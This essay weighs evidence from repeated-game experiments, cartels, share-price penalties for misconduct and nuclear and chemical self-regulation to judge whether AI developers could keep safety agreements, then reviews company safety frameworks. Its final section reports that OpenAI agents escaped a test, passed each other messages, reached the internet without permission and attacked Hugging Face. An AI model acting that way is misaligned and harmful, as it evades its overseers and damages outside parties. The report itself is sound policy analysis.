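Making every payoff in a repeated game a million times larger would not change the minimum discount factor or the confidence needed to cooperate first, so the small sums are less of a problem than they might seem. People may think harder when more is at stake, but there is no obvious reason larger sums alone would make them more or less careful.

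The lack of a real catastrophe is a more serious limitation. In the online race, the worst outcome was losing a few pounds, and it could happen only to a winner, so a player's haste could not hurt a rival who came second or anyone outside the game. The experiment therefore can't show whether fear of a shared disaster would restrain companies, or whether each would ignore harm that fell mostly on others.

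The online players saw every choice their rival made, along with the rival's progress and current risk. AI developers don't usually see how carefully their rivals test, so mutual restraint is probably harder for them than it was for the players.

Companies can talk to each other, but most of these experiments kept players anonymous and silent. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite work by Charness in which players of a Stag Hunt usually reached the better outcome when one of them could send the other a message first. Talking may help less in a single prisoner's dilemma, but in a long enough repeated game, a public commitment could reduce doubt about whether the other side will start out careful.

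The percentages from these experiments are therefore poor forecasts of what AI companies will do. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable, especially the finding that people cooperate more when cooperating first is less risky. That finding held in experiments with students in Los Angeles and New York under different rules, and it doesn't depend on how much money was involved. Results from language models apply most directly to the models themselves, which matters if companies let AI agents negotiate or set the pace of research for them.

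## Cartels and the market penalty for misconduct

The volunteers in these experiments risked a few dollars, but members of a cartel, a group of firms that agree to limit competition and charge more, can have years of profit at stake. Each firm could earn more for a while by secretly undercutting the others, and no court will enforce the agreement. Cartels are therefore a good test of whether the shadow of the future restrains real companies.

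### A railway cartel in the 1880s

The Joint Executive Committee, one of the most studied cartels, fixed the price American railways charged to carry freight such as grain between Chicago and the East Coast. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly figures from 1880 to 1886 and found that changes in demand and costs alone could not explain the cartel's prices, because the railways had switched between colluding and fighting price wars. In Green and Porter's theory, such price wars are punishments that deter secret cheating. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, found some support for this explanation.

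The railways could also foresee losing business to boats whenever the Great Lakes opened to shipping. Lobato and Walsh, in *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, show that a cartel expecting a large and lasting fall in demand can't hold the most profitable price until the fall arrives, because its members have less future profit to protect. The number of weeks left before the lakes opened helped explain when the railways cut their official price. This resembles the loss of restraint before a known last round, except that the railways could lower their price and still keep the agreement.

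Debt may also have weakened the cartel. *The JEC Revisited* compares the railways, which had borrowed heavily, with a cartel of express parcel carriers that were all creditors. The parcel cartel had no breakdowns in the same period. Two cartels are too few to prove much, but a company struggling to repay its debts has a reason to value money now over money later. For the same reason, an AI developer that borrows heavily to build data centres might be less likely to keep to an agreement not to cut corners.

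### How long cartels last and what ends them

The railway cartel was unusually fragile. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed studies of cartels in many countries and found that the average cartel lasts about five years. Many collapse within a year, many last five to ten years, and a few last decades. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before it first broke down.

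Levenstein and Suslow also examined 50 cartel episodes in 19 industries, including the railways. New competitors ended just over a third of them, and disagreements over terms, such as each member's share of sales, ended about a quarter. War ended 15% and legal action a little over 10%. Cheating ended only three of the 50. Cheating and disagreement together are blamed for 24% to 59% of breakdowns in four samples of international cartels, which don't separate the two.

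Cheating destroyed few cartels, but members may still have been tempted to cheat. The American company Dow had agreed to leave some regions to German bromine producers. When war stopped the Germans from exporting, Dow saw that they could no longer punish it and began selling in those regions. The threat of punishment had probably restrained Dow until then.

The prominence of disagreement supports Fearon's argument that patient rivals may find it harder to agree on terms than to enforce them. Cartels also attract new competitors by raising prices, and leading AI developers that slowed down for safety would face a similar danger because others would have time to catch up.

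Fast growth also seems to weaken cartels, although in theory it should strengthen them by making the future more valuable. British industries with moderate growth were more likely to have cartels than those growing or shrinking rapidly. Levenstein and Suslow report the explanation that very rapid growth creates uncertainty and attracts new firms. This is a reason to give the theoretical benefit less weight in an industry growing as fast as AI.

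The evidence on cartel size is more encouraging. In one American sample, 64% of cartels with more than ten members lasted at least six years, compared with 52% of smaller ones. Trade associations usually organised the large cartels, so an industry with several leading developers might manage restraint if it had a body to collect information and settle disputes. However, the sample contains only cartels that the government prosecuted, and large ones may be easier to catch.

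Cartels also learn from failure. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade, largely without success, before forming a cartel in 1894 with better ways of checking on members. With a stronger trade association, they formed another in 1906 that lasted 50 years.

### How sugar refiners dealt with cheating

*Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (Genesove and Mullin, 2001) draws on detailed notes of a cartel's weekly meetings, which give an unusually close view of how it worked. The cartel was the Sugar Institute, a trade association set up by American sugar refiners. It standardised how refiners did business, which made price cuts easier to see, but it did not fix prices or output.

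The refiners used their meetings to interpret the rules and adapt them as conditions changed. A refiner could explain an unusual decision before the others mistook it for cheating, and a refiner accused of cheating could present evidence in its defence. Members kept finding new ways to cheat, and the group responded with new restrictions.

When the refiners found a breach, they seldom retaliated in full. Outside the South, they either ignored it or matched it, without returning to open competition. This response was closer to Tit for Tat with some forgiveness than to the grim trigger, which would have cost everyone much more.

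Other cartels punished violations in ways that compensated the victims. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, a company that sold more than its quota had to buy from a member that had sold less than its own quota, and it did so the following year. Bromine producers usually settled violations with a payment from one firm to another. Both arrangements resemble the renegotiation-proof punishment in which a culprit holds back while its victim gains.

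Levenstein and Suslow conclude that successful cartels would rather invest in monitoring their members than fight price wars over suspected cheating. Some European cartels sent their sales figures to Fides, a Swiss company that returned only the combined totals. An outside evaluator could similarly confirm that each AI developer had carried out its tests without revealing to the others what its models could do.

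### How far a safety agreement resembles a cartel

AI developers could borrow the refiners' methods without copying their purpose. If every developer ran the same tests and reported them in the same form, rivals would notice a missing result sooner. Developers could also meet regularly to establish whether a company had cut a corner or found a quicker method that was just as thorough. These meetings would matter more for safety than they did for sugar, because the quality of a test is much harder to check than a price.

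AI developers have a weaker motive for restraint than cartel members, though, because much of the benefit of careful development goes to people outside the industry, whereas cartel members keep the extra profit from high prices. A developer that would gain little from a safety agreement has little to lose if it collapses. The cartel record may therefore make safety agreements look easier to sustain than they are, unless developers believe a disaster would badly hurt them too.

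Producers can also form a new cartel after one fails, though they lose profits in the meantime. Aluminium producers formed six cartels between 1901 and 1931, and sugar producers formed seven between 1926 and 1978. If an AI safety agreement broke down just as racing became most dangerous, its members might not get another chance.

Competition law is a further obstacle, because regular meetings between rivals can look like collusion even if their purpose is safety. A government can lift this obstacle temporarily, as the United States did between 1933 and 1935, when it exempted about 700 industry codes from its competition laws in return for better pay and rights for workers. One study of the steel industry found that producers kept cooperating after the Supreme Court struck down the arrangement, because the arrangement had taught them how. A temporary exemption for AI safety might also lead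 companies to keep cooperating after it ends, though it could teach them to fix prices too.

The record probably makes cartels look more durable than they are. A group whose first meeting ends in an argument may leave no documents for historians or prosecutors to find. If the cartels we know about lasted five years on average, and for each of them another collapsed after six months without leaving a trace, the true average would be less than three years. The most successful secret cartels may also never come to light, which would bias the record the other way. Known cartels show that companies can restrain themselves for years without a court, but we can't infer from them how often an attempt succeeds.

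### What false accounts cost a company

Customers, lenders and investors, like its rivals, can punish a company, and share prices give a rough measure of how severely. An event study compares the change in a company's share price on the day of some news with the change in the whole market. The difference estimates what investors expect the news to cost the company.

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, applied this method to 585 companies that American authorities pursued for misrepresenting their finances between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged only $23.5 million per company, but the companies lost an average of 38% of their market value when news of the misconduct came out.

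For a company worth $1 billion, that is a loss of $380 million. About $93 million of it would correct a share price that the false accounts had inflated, and about $33 million would reflect expected fines and lawsuits. Karpoff and colleagues attribute the remaining $250 million or so to lost reputation, meaning the profit that investors expect the company to lose as customers buy less and suppliers and lenders demand better terms.

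On these estimates, the reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties. This loss was larger for companies that relied more on unwritten understandings with the people they dealt with, as Klein and Leffler's theory of quality premiums would suggest.

### Why polluters lose less

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that the shares of companies that break environmental laws also fall, but only by about as much as the legal penalties would explain. The environmental figures below come from a summary of the study, under the same title, by the asset manager Mirova.

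| | False accounts | Environmental violations |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 585 companies, 1978–2002 | 478 violations, 1980–2000 |
| Average fall in share value | 38% over all announcements | 1.7% at the first report of an allegation |
| Part of the loss due to reputation | About two-thirds | About a fifth, statistically indistinguishable from zero |

The difference probably depends on who gets hurt. False accounts deceive investors and lenders, who protect themselves by selling their shares or charging more for loans. Pollution mostly hurts people who have no dealings with the company and so can't take their business elsewhere, while the company's customers still get the product they paid for. Mirova adds that share losses followed the size of the eventual fine and did not depend on the type of harm.

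The comparison doesn't control for other differences between the two kinds of misconduct. False accounts also show that managers are dishonest about the figures investors use to value a company, and many environmental violations may have been minor by comparison. But the explanation fits earlier work by some of the same researchers on other kinds of fraud whose victims did business with the company. They attributed more than 90% of the penalty to lost reputation.

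The same pattern holds for pollution in newer data. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the original analysis, confirmed its result, and applied the method to more recent violations. Share prices fell by less than before, and the reputational penalty was still insignificant on average, even though public concern about the environment might have been expected to make investors harsher. Investors do take some account of a company's environmental record, since Flammer (2013) found that share prices rose when companies announced eco-friendly initiatives.

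An AI developer that sold hospitals a system with faked test results would be cheating its own customers and could expect a heavy market penalty. The environmental cases are a better guide to what would happen if it skipped tests meant to stop criminals from using its model to attack strangers. A 1.7% fall in the value of a $100 billion company is a loss of $1.7 billion. If skipping the tests had earned the company more than that, its shareholders could still have gained overall after it was caught.

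Wehrly, a co-author of both environmental studies, concludes that legal penalties have a more important policy role where reputational penalties are small. Legal penalties may not fill that role reliably. In *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, an earlier version of the research, Lott, Karpoff and Rankine (1999) could explain very little of the variation in legal penalties, which supports the complaint that they are unpredictable.

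If a developer tells investors and customers that it always completes certain tests, skipping one deceives them, even if the tests protect only outsiders. Specific public commitments could therefore expose a company to some of the larger penalty for deceit. That would depend on customers and investors caring about the promise, and they might not if they thought the tests were a waste of money.

### What share prices can't measure

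Event studies of misconduct cover only companies that were caught. If a company has a one in four chance of being caught, the expected penalty is a quarter of what these studies measure, but nobody knows the true chance. Karpoff and colleagues note that there were about 40% as many enforcement actions for false accounts as companies that corrected their accounts, but they call estimates based on this ratio very rough. Some corrections fix honest mistakes, and some false accounts are never discovered.

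Lost reputation is also estimated by subtracting the other losses from the total, so the estimate may mistakenly include some losses that occur because investors learn that a business is weaker than they thought or expect new regulation. The estimate may also be too low, because the figures omit later losses at companies that left the stock market before their cases ended, and these companies tended to have done worst.

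Share prices reflect what investors expect on the day, which may turn out to be wrong. They also measure the loss to shareholders, while the managers who chose to cut corners may have left with their bonuses. The method doesn't work for privately owned companies, because they have no public share price.

None of these samples tells us how markets would respond to a catastrophe that did more harm than the whole company was worth.

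### When one carmaker's cheating could hurt the others

In September 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of programming its diesel cars to reduce emissions only during official tests. The extra pollution harmed outsiders, and Volkswagen had also deceived its customers by advertising the cars as clean.

A scandal like this can help a company's rivals, because customers who leave the company have to buy from someone else. The scandal can also hurt those rivals. Buyers who had trusted German carmakers as a group, or diesel cars in general, now had a reason to doubt BMW and Mercedes-Benz too.

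An AI company could suffer in the same way if a competitor hid dangerous test results and customers stopped trusting any developer's safety claims. The company could protect itself by supporting an outside inspector whose findings let customers tell careful developers from careless ones.

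## Industries that policed themselves

Two American industries have tried to police their own members, each after a disaster at one company hurt the whole industry. The nuclear industry gave its inspectors real power, and reactors became much more reliable. The chemical industry let companies assess themselves, and those that took part cut their pollution no faster than those that didn't.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

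In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Shares in electric utilities fell across the industry. A presidential commission investigated, and the utilities responded by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards at every plant. Its founding chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee" (Rees, 1994, *Hostages of Each Other*, quoted in Barnett and King, 2008, *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*).

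INPO's president, Jim Ellis, explained its methods to another presidential commission in 2010, as reported in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Experts from INPO and other utilities review each plant about every two years. Some 13,000 people have served as reviewers, and they take good ideas home. The utility's chief executive hears the findings in person. INPO also gives the plant a numerical rating, which the industry's own insurer considers when setting the plant's premium.

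INPO gathers the chief executives in a closed session once a year and shows them a ranking from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Those executives also control INPO, whose board consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member utilities at the time of the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. The directors knew that a careless member could ruin them too, which gave them a reason not to be as lenient as an inspectorate run by the companies it inspects might be.

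In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some utilities to shut plants down or delay starting them until they had fixed specific safety problems. It could also turn to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that INPO twice showed the NRC its assessment of a member. The NRC then made its own inspection, and in one case ordered a shutdown.

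Unlike a threat to race, these penalties don't endanger the punisher. A higher premium or a forced shutdown hurts the careless utility without making anyone else's reactor less safe. The threat is also believable because the insurer and the regulator have their own reasons to carry it out.

### Did INPO make reactors safer?

Ellis said that a typical American reactor produced about 63% of its maximum possible output in the 1980s and about 91% by 2010. Automatic shutdowns at the average reactor fell from about seven a year to none. Workers' routine radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level.

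It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused. INPO reviews every American plant, so there are no unreviewed plants to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and utilities had a reason to improve because a plant earns more when it runs without interruption.

Ellis's figures also measure reliability better than they measure the risk of a catastrophe. Counting meltdowns would be more direct, but they are too rare to show whether INPO reduced that risk. Suppose each of 100 reactors had a 1 in 2,000 chance of a meltdown every year, and INPO did nothing to reduce it. There would still be a 22% chance of 30 years without a meltdown.

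INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity in the reactor's steel lid. The damage had grown for years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had stopped it. Congressional auditors urged the NRC to deal with the resulting issues more aggressively, in a report included in the record of a 2004 U.S. Senate hearing.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) probably deserves some credit, because utilities closed plants at its urging that they would otherwise have kept running. But nobody has shown how far it reduced the chance of a major accident.

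### Chemicals after Bhopal

In December 1984 toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Dave Buzelli, then a vice president of Dow Chemical, later said companies learned from Bhopal that even the best safety record would not protect them from someone else's accident. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant told companies apart.

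The chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, a programme that began in Canada in the mid-1980s. The main American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, made it a condition of membership in 1989. By 2000, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted a version of it.

Members had to follow ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but the programme did not set the results they had to achieve. For example, it required continuing reductions in waste, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

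King and Lenox tested whether this was enough. American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government, and the researchers used these reports for 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of product.

Large and well-known companies were especially likely to belong to the programme, probably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to belong.

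The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but members improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler calculations, members improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, partly because the estimate then relied only on companies that joined or left during the study.

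The study may understate the programme's effect. After 1990 non-members began improving faster while members kept their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have directed public attention towards companies outside it, in which case it helped to reduce pollution in a way that a comparison with non-members can't show. The study also covers only toxic releases. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002) describes interviews at 16 member companies, all of which had begun to demand much more of the firms that distributed their chemicals.

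The trade association tightened the programme from 1996. It set a deadline for members to adopt every practice and gave a board committee the names of those that were behind. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* reports that by 2002 the association had added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. King and Lenox's results therefore come from a programme without penalties, and they are good evidence that such a programme is not enough.

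### How other companies' shares recovered

Responsible Care did help the industry in another way. Barnett and King studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed people at chemical plants and refineries, excluding Bhopal. In an event study, they measured how news of each accident affected the share prices of other companies with chemical operations over the next five days.

| When the accident happened | Average loss to other companies in the same line of business |
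|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began | Negligible |

For a company worth $10 billion, another firm's accident cost about $30 million before Bhopal and $110 million in the five years after it.

The improvement came because accidents at member companies did less harm to other companies. Before the programme, an accident at a member of the trade association harmed other companies more than an accident at a non-member, but afterwards it did not. Companies that stayed out benefited as much as those that joined. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, which followed the chemical industry for ten years, finds evidence that companies took part anyway to keep a generally useful institution going.

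Barnett and King think better communication explains the change. Members gave thousands of plant tours, told neighbours about the risks and helped each other respond to accidents. The researchers also checked whether investors had just forgotten Bhopal, but the passage of time did not explain the change. This supports their account, though a comparison of periods can't rule out every other cause. Members may also have become better at preventing accidents, which would not show up in the data on toxic releases.

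If Barnett and King are right, the programme also gave companies less reason to put pressure on careless rivals, because a rival's accidents no longer reduced their own value. An AI industry body that was better at explaining accidents than preventing them could have the same effect.

### What made the difference

The clearest difference between the two programmes is that INPO's members faced penalties. In *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, Lenox (2003) summarises his and Nash's comparison of four trade-association programmes, which used data on more than 4,000 American companies in the chemical, textile and paper industries. Polluters were especially likely to join at least one of the programmes, and cleaner companies to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had expelled members for breaking the rules. Four programmes are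 too few to prove that expulsion made the difference, but the explanation is plausible because a polluter gains little from joining if it must either improve or leave.

Under competition law, companies can expel a member from an association, but they generally can't fine it or organise a boycott. Outsiders have more freedom. Nash describes how chemical manufacturers, as part of Responsible Care, began inspecting the distributors that handled their products. The distributors' own association responded by requiring outside verification. It expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to take part, and later expelled nine more for refusing inspections of their premises.

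A distributor that failed to satisfy the manufacturers could lose their business, which probably mattered more to it than a trade association's disapproval. Large customers could put similar pressure on AI developers by buying only from those that passed an outside inspection. Nash cautions, however, that researchers still needed to test whether stronger programmes like this one improved environmental results.

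INPO also had fewer members than Responsible Care, and its members had more in common. Government regulation limited competition between utilities, so one could teach another how to run a reactor without losing many customers. Such cooperation may become harder as new companies enter the industry. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, Place says INPO has had little communication with some new reactor companies, many of which are developing very small reactors. The leading AI developers are few, like the utilities, but they compete at least as hard as chemical companies.

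Inspectors also need something to measure. A utility can't easily hide how often its reactor shuts down, while Responsible Care mainly checked whether a company had the right procedures. Even good measurements can mislead if they track the wrong danger. The Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual*, part of the official inquiry into the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, describes how BP reported that injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% after 1999. BP was watching for accidents to individual workers and paying too little attention to the risk of explosions. In 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An AI developer could likewise report fewer harmful answers from its chatbot while neglecting the risk of losing control of a more capable system.

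The two industries also differed in the threat their members shared. A fishing village that overfishes loses its fish, however well it manages its reputation. King and Lenox argue that pollution hurts chemical companies mainly through public opinion, which they can try to change without polluting less. Utilities faced public opinion too, but the NRC could inspect their plants and close them, so publicity alone would not protect them. No comparable regulator audited Responsible Care.

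Two cases can't show which of these conditions matters most, since INPO had nearly all of them and Responsible Care had few. But the distributors' case suggests that an industry can impose penalties even when its firms compete hard, if a customer or supplier has the power to insist on them.

### For and against letting an industry police itself

The best argument for self-regulation is that people who run dangerous systems know things about them that a government inspector may not. An engineer from a rival AI company might see at once that a safety test was too easy. Peer reviewers can ask for excellence, while a regulator can usually demand only compliance with the law. Companies can also change their own standards without waiting for a legislature, and a chief executive may find it harder to dismiss criticism from other chief executives than from officials. Companies that operate worldwide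 can apply one standard across borders, and King argues in *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* (Tuck School of Business) that "firms can regulate where nations cannot".

But membership can also help a careless company hide. King and Lenox write that a shared standard can act as a "smoke screen", making companies look alike when outsiders can't see what each one does. After an accident, a member can point to the programme as evidence that it took reasonable care. Without the programme, each company would have had to answer its critics in its own way, and the differences might have revealed which ones were serious.

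Self-regulation can also delay laws. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model companies that restrain themselves to prevent political action. Campaigning for a law is costly, so companies can discourage it by voluntarily doing enough that a law no longer seems worth the effort. This restraint is real, but it only has to go far enough to stop the campaign. If the threat of a law then fades, companies lose much of their reason for restraint.

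The objections are strongest when an industry body replaces government, and much weaker when the two work together. The Oil Spill Commission concluded that the offshore oil industry would not reduce its risks enough without effective government oversight, but that oversight alone could not reduce them as far as possible. William Reilly, one of the commission's leaders, wanted an oil industry version of INPO, but told Reuters that it should be "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority" (Insurance Journal, *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety*, 2010). For AI, the record similarly supports using peer inspectors who can report a developer to a regulator with the power to stop it.

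### When the first disaster may be the last

INPO and Responsible Care both followed disasters that their industries survived. Barnett and King cite research suggesting that competitors often come together because of a crisis, and give the example of Maine's lobster industry, which began regulating itself after its fishery collapsed. The American oil industry adopted an environmental code in 1990, a year after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska. Industries without such a shock seldom go this far. Nash found that only about seven of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States had environmental codes.

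A disaster shows companies that they share a danger, but they can respond only if they survive it. Suppose that each year AI development has a 10% chance of an accident serious enough to unite the industry and a 1% chance of a catastrophe that ends the industry. The chance that the catastrophe comes first is about 9%. If the industry took five years to respond to a warning, as American chemical companies did, the chance of a catastrophe before any programme began would be about 14%. If catastrophes were as likely as warnings, a catastrophe would come first half the time.

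A clear warning may not prevent further accidents. BP had three potentially deadly accidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000. After the Texas City explosion, an independent panel found that BP had missed the chance to learn from those accidents. Three years after the panel reported, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, which was drilling a well for BP, killed 11 people.

AI companies have also had warnings, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. If they expect that a later accident could be unrecoverable, they need inspectors and penalties in place before it happens. They would have to agree to these because of near misses and test results, which are easier to explain away than Three Mile Island or Bhopal.

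## AI companies' safety promises and what breaking them has cost

AI companies began making public safety promises before any of them had a serious accident. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI told the White House that they would test new models before release, let outsiders test them, and publish what the models could do and where they fell short. Sixteen companies went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a framework stating what level of risk it would not accept, and not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

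Neither set of promises came with a penalty. Four more companies later joined the Seoul commitments, but only twelve have published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Such promises can still restrain a company if it thinks breaking them might lead its rivals to stop being careful too, or its customers, staff and investors to leave.

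### What the frameworks allow if a rival is careless

When OpenAI announced a new version of its framework in April 2025, it wrote that if a rival "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions: it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, then announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

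This is a conditional strategy, like Tit for Tat. It should reassure a careful rival, because OpenAI reserves the right to lower its safety standards only after another company does. A careless rival can also see that any advantage may not last. But the strategy gives the least careful company some control over how careful OpenAI is.

Companies that underestimate each other's safeguards could keep lowering their own in response. Suppose two companies both have safeguards worth 80 points out of 100. Each is willing to drop to 5 points above the other, and each underestimates the other by 10 points. The first company thinks its rival is at 70, so it drops to 75. The rival then thinks the first company is at 65, so it drops to 70. Each company's cut leads the other to cut further, although neither set out to be careless. OpenAI's promise to confirm the facts first is meant to prevent this, but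 to keep it, OpenAI would have to learn a good deal about what its rival does in private.

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google ordinarily considers what other public models can already do, among other factors, when deciding whether to release a model. Google reasons that if those models are about as capable as its own and have few safeguards, its release probably adds little risk. The company can also accept security that matches what other companies apply to similar models. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

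Google's reasoning makes sense for a single release, since a criminal who can already get help from one model gains little from a second. But once three companies have released equally dangerous models, persuading one of them to add safeguards no longer helps, because criminals can use the other two. All three would have to act together. Google acknowledges that some precautions protect society only if every relevant company takes them.

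### Anthropic's promise to stop

In 2023 Anthropic made a stronger promise than it does today, committing to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of its industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Semafor quoted one executive as saying that it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors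 are blazing ahead".

Anthropic replaced the old promise with three that depend on its competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could do the work of all its researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
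| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case | To delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The first promise resembles the pacing pattern in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a leader may wait for its rival to catch up. The promise's value depends on the length of Anthropic's lead. If the nearest competitor is three months behind and doesn't pause, Anthropic has promised to wait at most about three months.

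The second is a promise to be careful if everyone else is, which suits a Stag Hunt. But it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive company can prevent it from applying. With four competitors, each with an 80% chance of providing that evidence, the promise would apply only 41% of the time.

The three promises don't cover a close race against a competitor that is careless or won't disclose its safety work. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations outside the promises, but it does not commit to it. A rival most needs to know what Anthropic would do in such a race, and the old policy was clearer about this.

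But the old answer may not have been believable, since Anthropic now argues that stopping alone could make the world less safe. The new policy is probably a more honest description of how the company would behave. Rivals can also copy it more easily, because they would not risk being the only one to stop.

In November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on the models it expects to build, not on those it has. In July, the company had narrowed the threshold so that steady or slowing progress would not count, however much AI was contributing. It still declared the threshold met, which is some evidence against the suspicion that companies always redefine a limit when they get near it.

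Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of that month so that safety and security could keep up. Its written policy required such a pause only if the company believed it had a significant lead.

It is hard to tell how much dropping the original promise hurt Anthropic. By November the company was preparing to list its shares, but that doesn't show how investors or customers judged the change.

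Anthropic has published nine versions of its safety policy since 2023, five of them in 2026. It promises to publish each change, but it may do so on the day the change takes effect. Rivals and customers can therefore see when the company weakens a promise, but they may have no time to object beforehand.

### Late reports at Google and xAI

A missing safety report is the easiest breach to spot, because anyone can check whether a company has published one. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without the usual report on its tests. Google called the release experimental and published the report some weeks later. In August, 60 British members of parliament signed a letter accusing the company of breaking the commitment it had made in Seoul. Google denied this, and the model remained one of the most widely used in the world.

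xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had also signed the Seoul commitments. It missed its own deadline in May 2025 for a final safety framework, and in July it released Grok 4 with no safety report at all. That same week, an earlier version of its chatbot had praised Hitler in public posts. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the missing report by name, which is unusual between competitors.

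Within days, the US Department of Defense gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million. It offered Anthropic, Google and OpenAI contracts with the same ceiling, so a company that had published no report could earn as much as each of the three that normally did. xAI published its framework and a short report on Grok 4 in August. The criticism may have sped up publication, but the report still came too late to help anyone judge the model's safety before its release.

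Both cases involve paperwork, and both companies' customers had little reason to think the missing tests would affect them. A breach that harms someone shows more about whether reputation restrains AI companies.

### The escape that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an OpenAI team had noticed in late May that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant, and testing resumed. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

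OpenAI took about eight weeks to understand what its models were doing. During that time, a rival hoping to respond to carelessness at OpenAI would have known nothing about it.

There is also some evidence of corner-cutting. Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI in October about two employees who, months before the attack, had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. According to New York Times reporting cited by the lawmakers, the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026) adds in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings when it answered an earlier letter.

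Customers do not seem to have left in large numbers. OpenAI told investors that its revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, which began three weeks before it disclosed the escape, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Demand for its newer models helped. An outsider could not tell from that figure whether the incident had modestly reduced sales. If it had cut them by 5%, revenue would otherwise have grown by about 58%.

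The result fits the pattern of environmental violations, where companies lose little reputation if the victims are strangers. OpenAI reported that the escape did not affect its customers' data or interrupt its products. Hugging Face suffered the harm. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for a full account of the attack and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. He had no obvious way to make OpenAI provide either.

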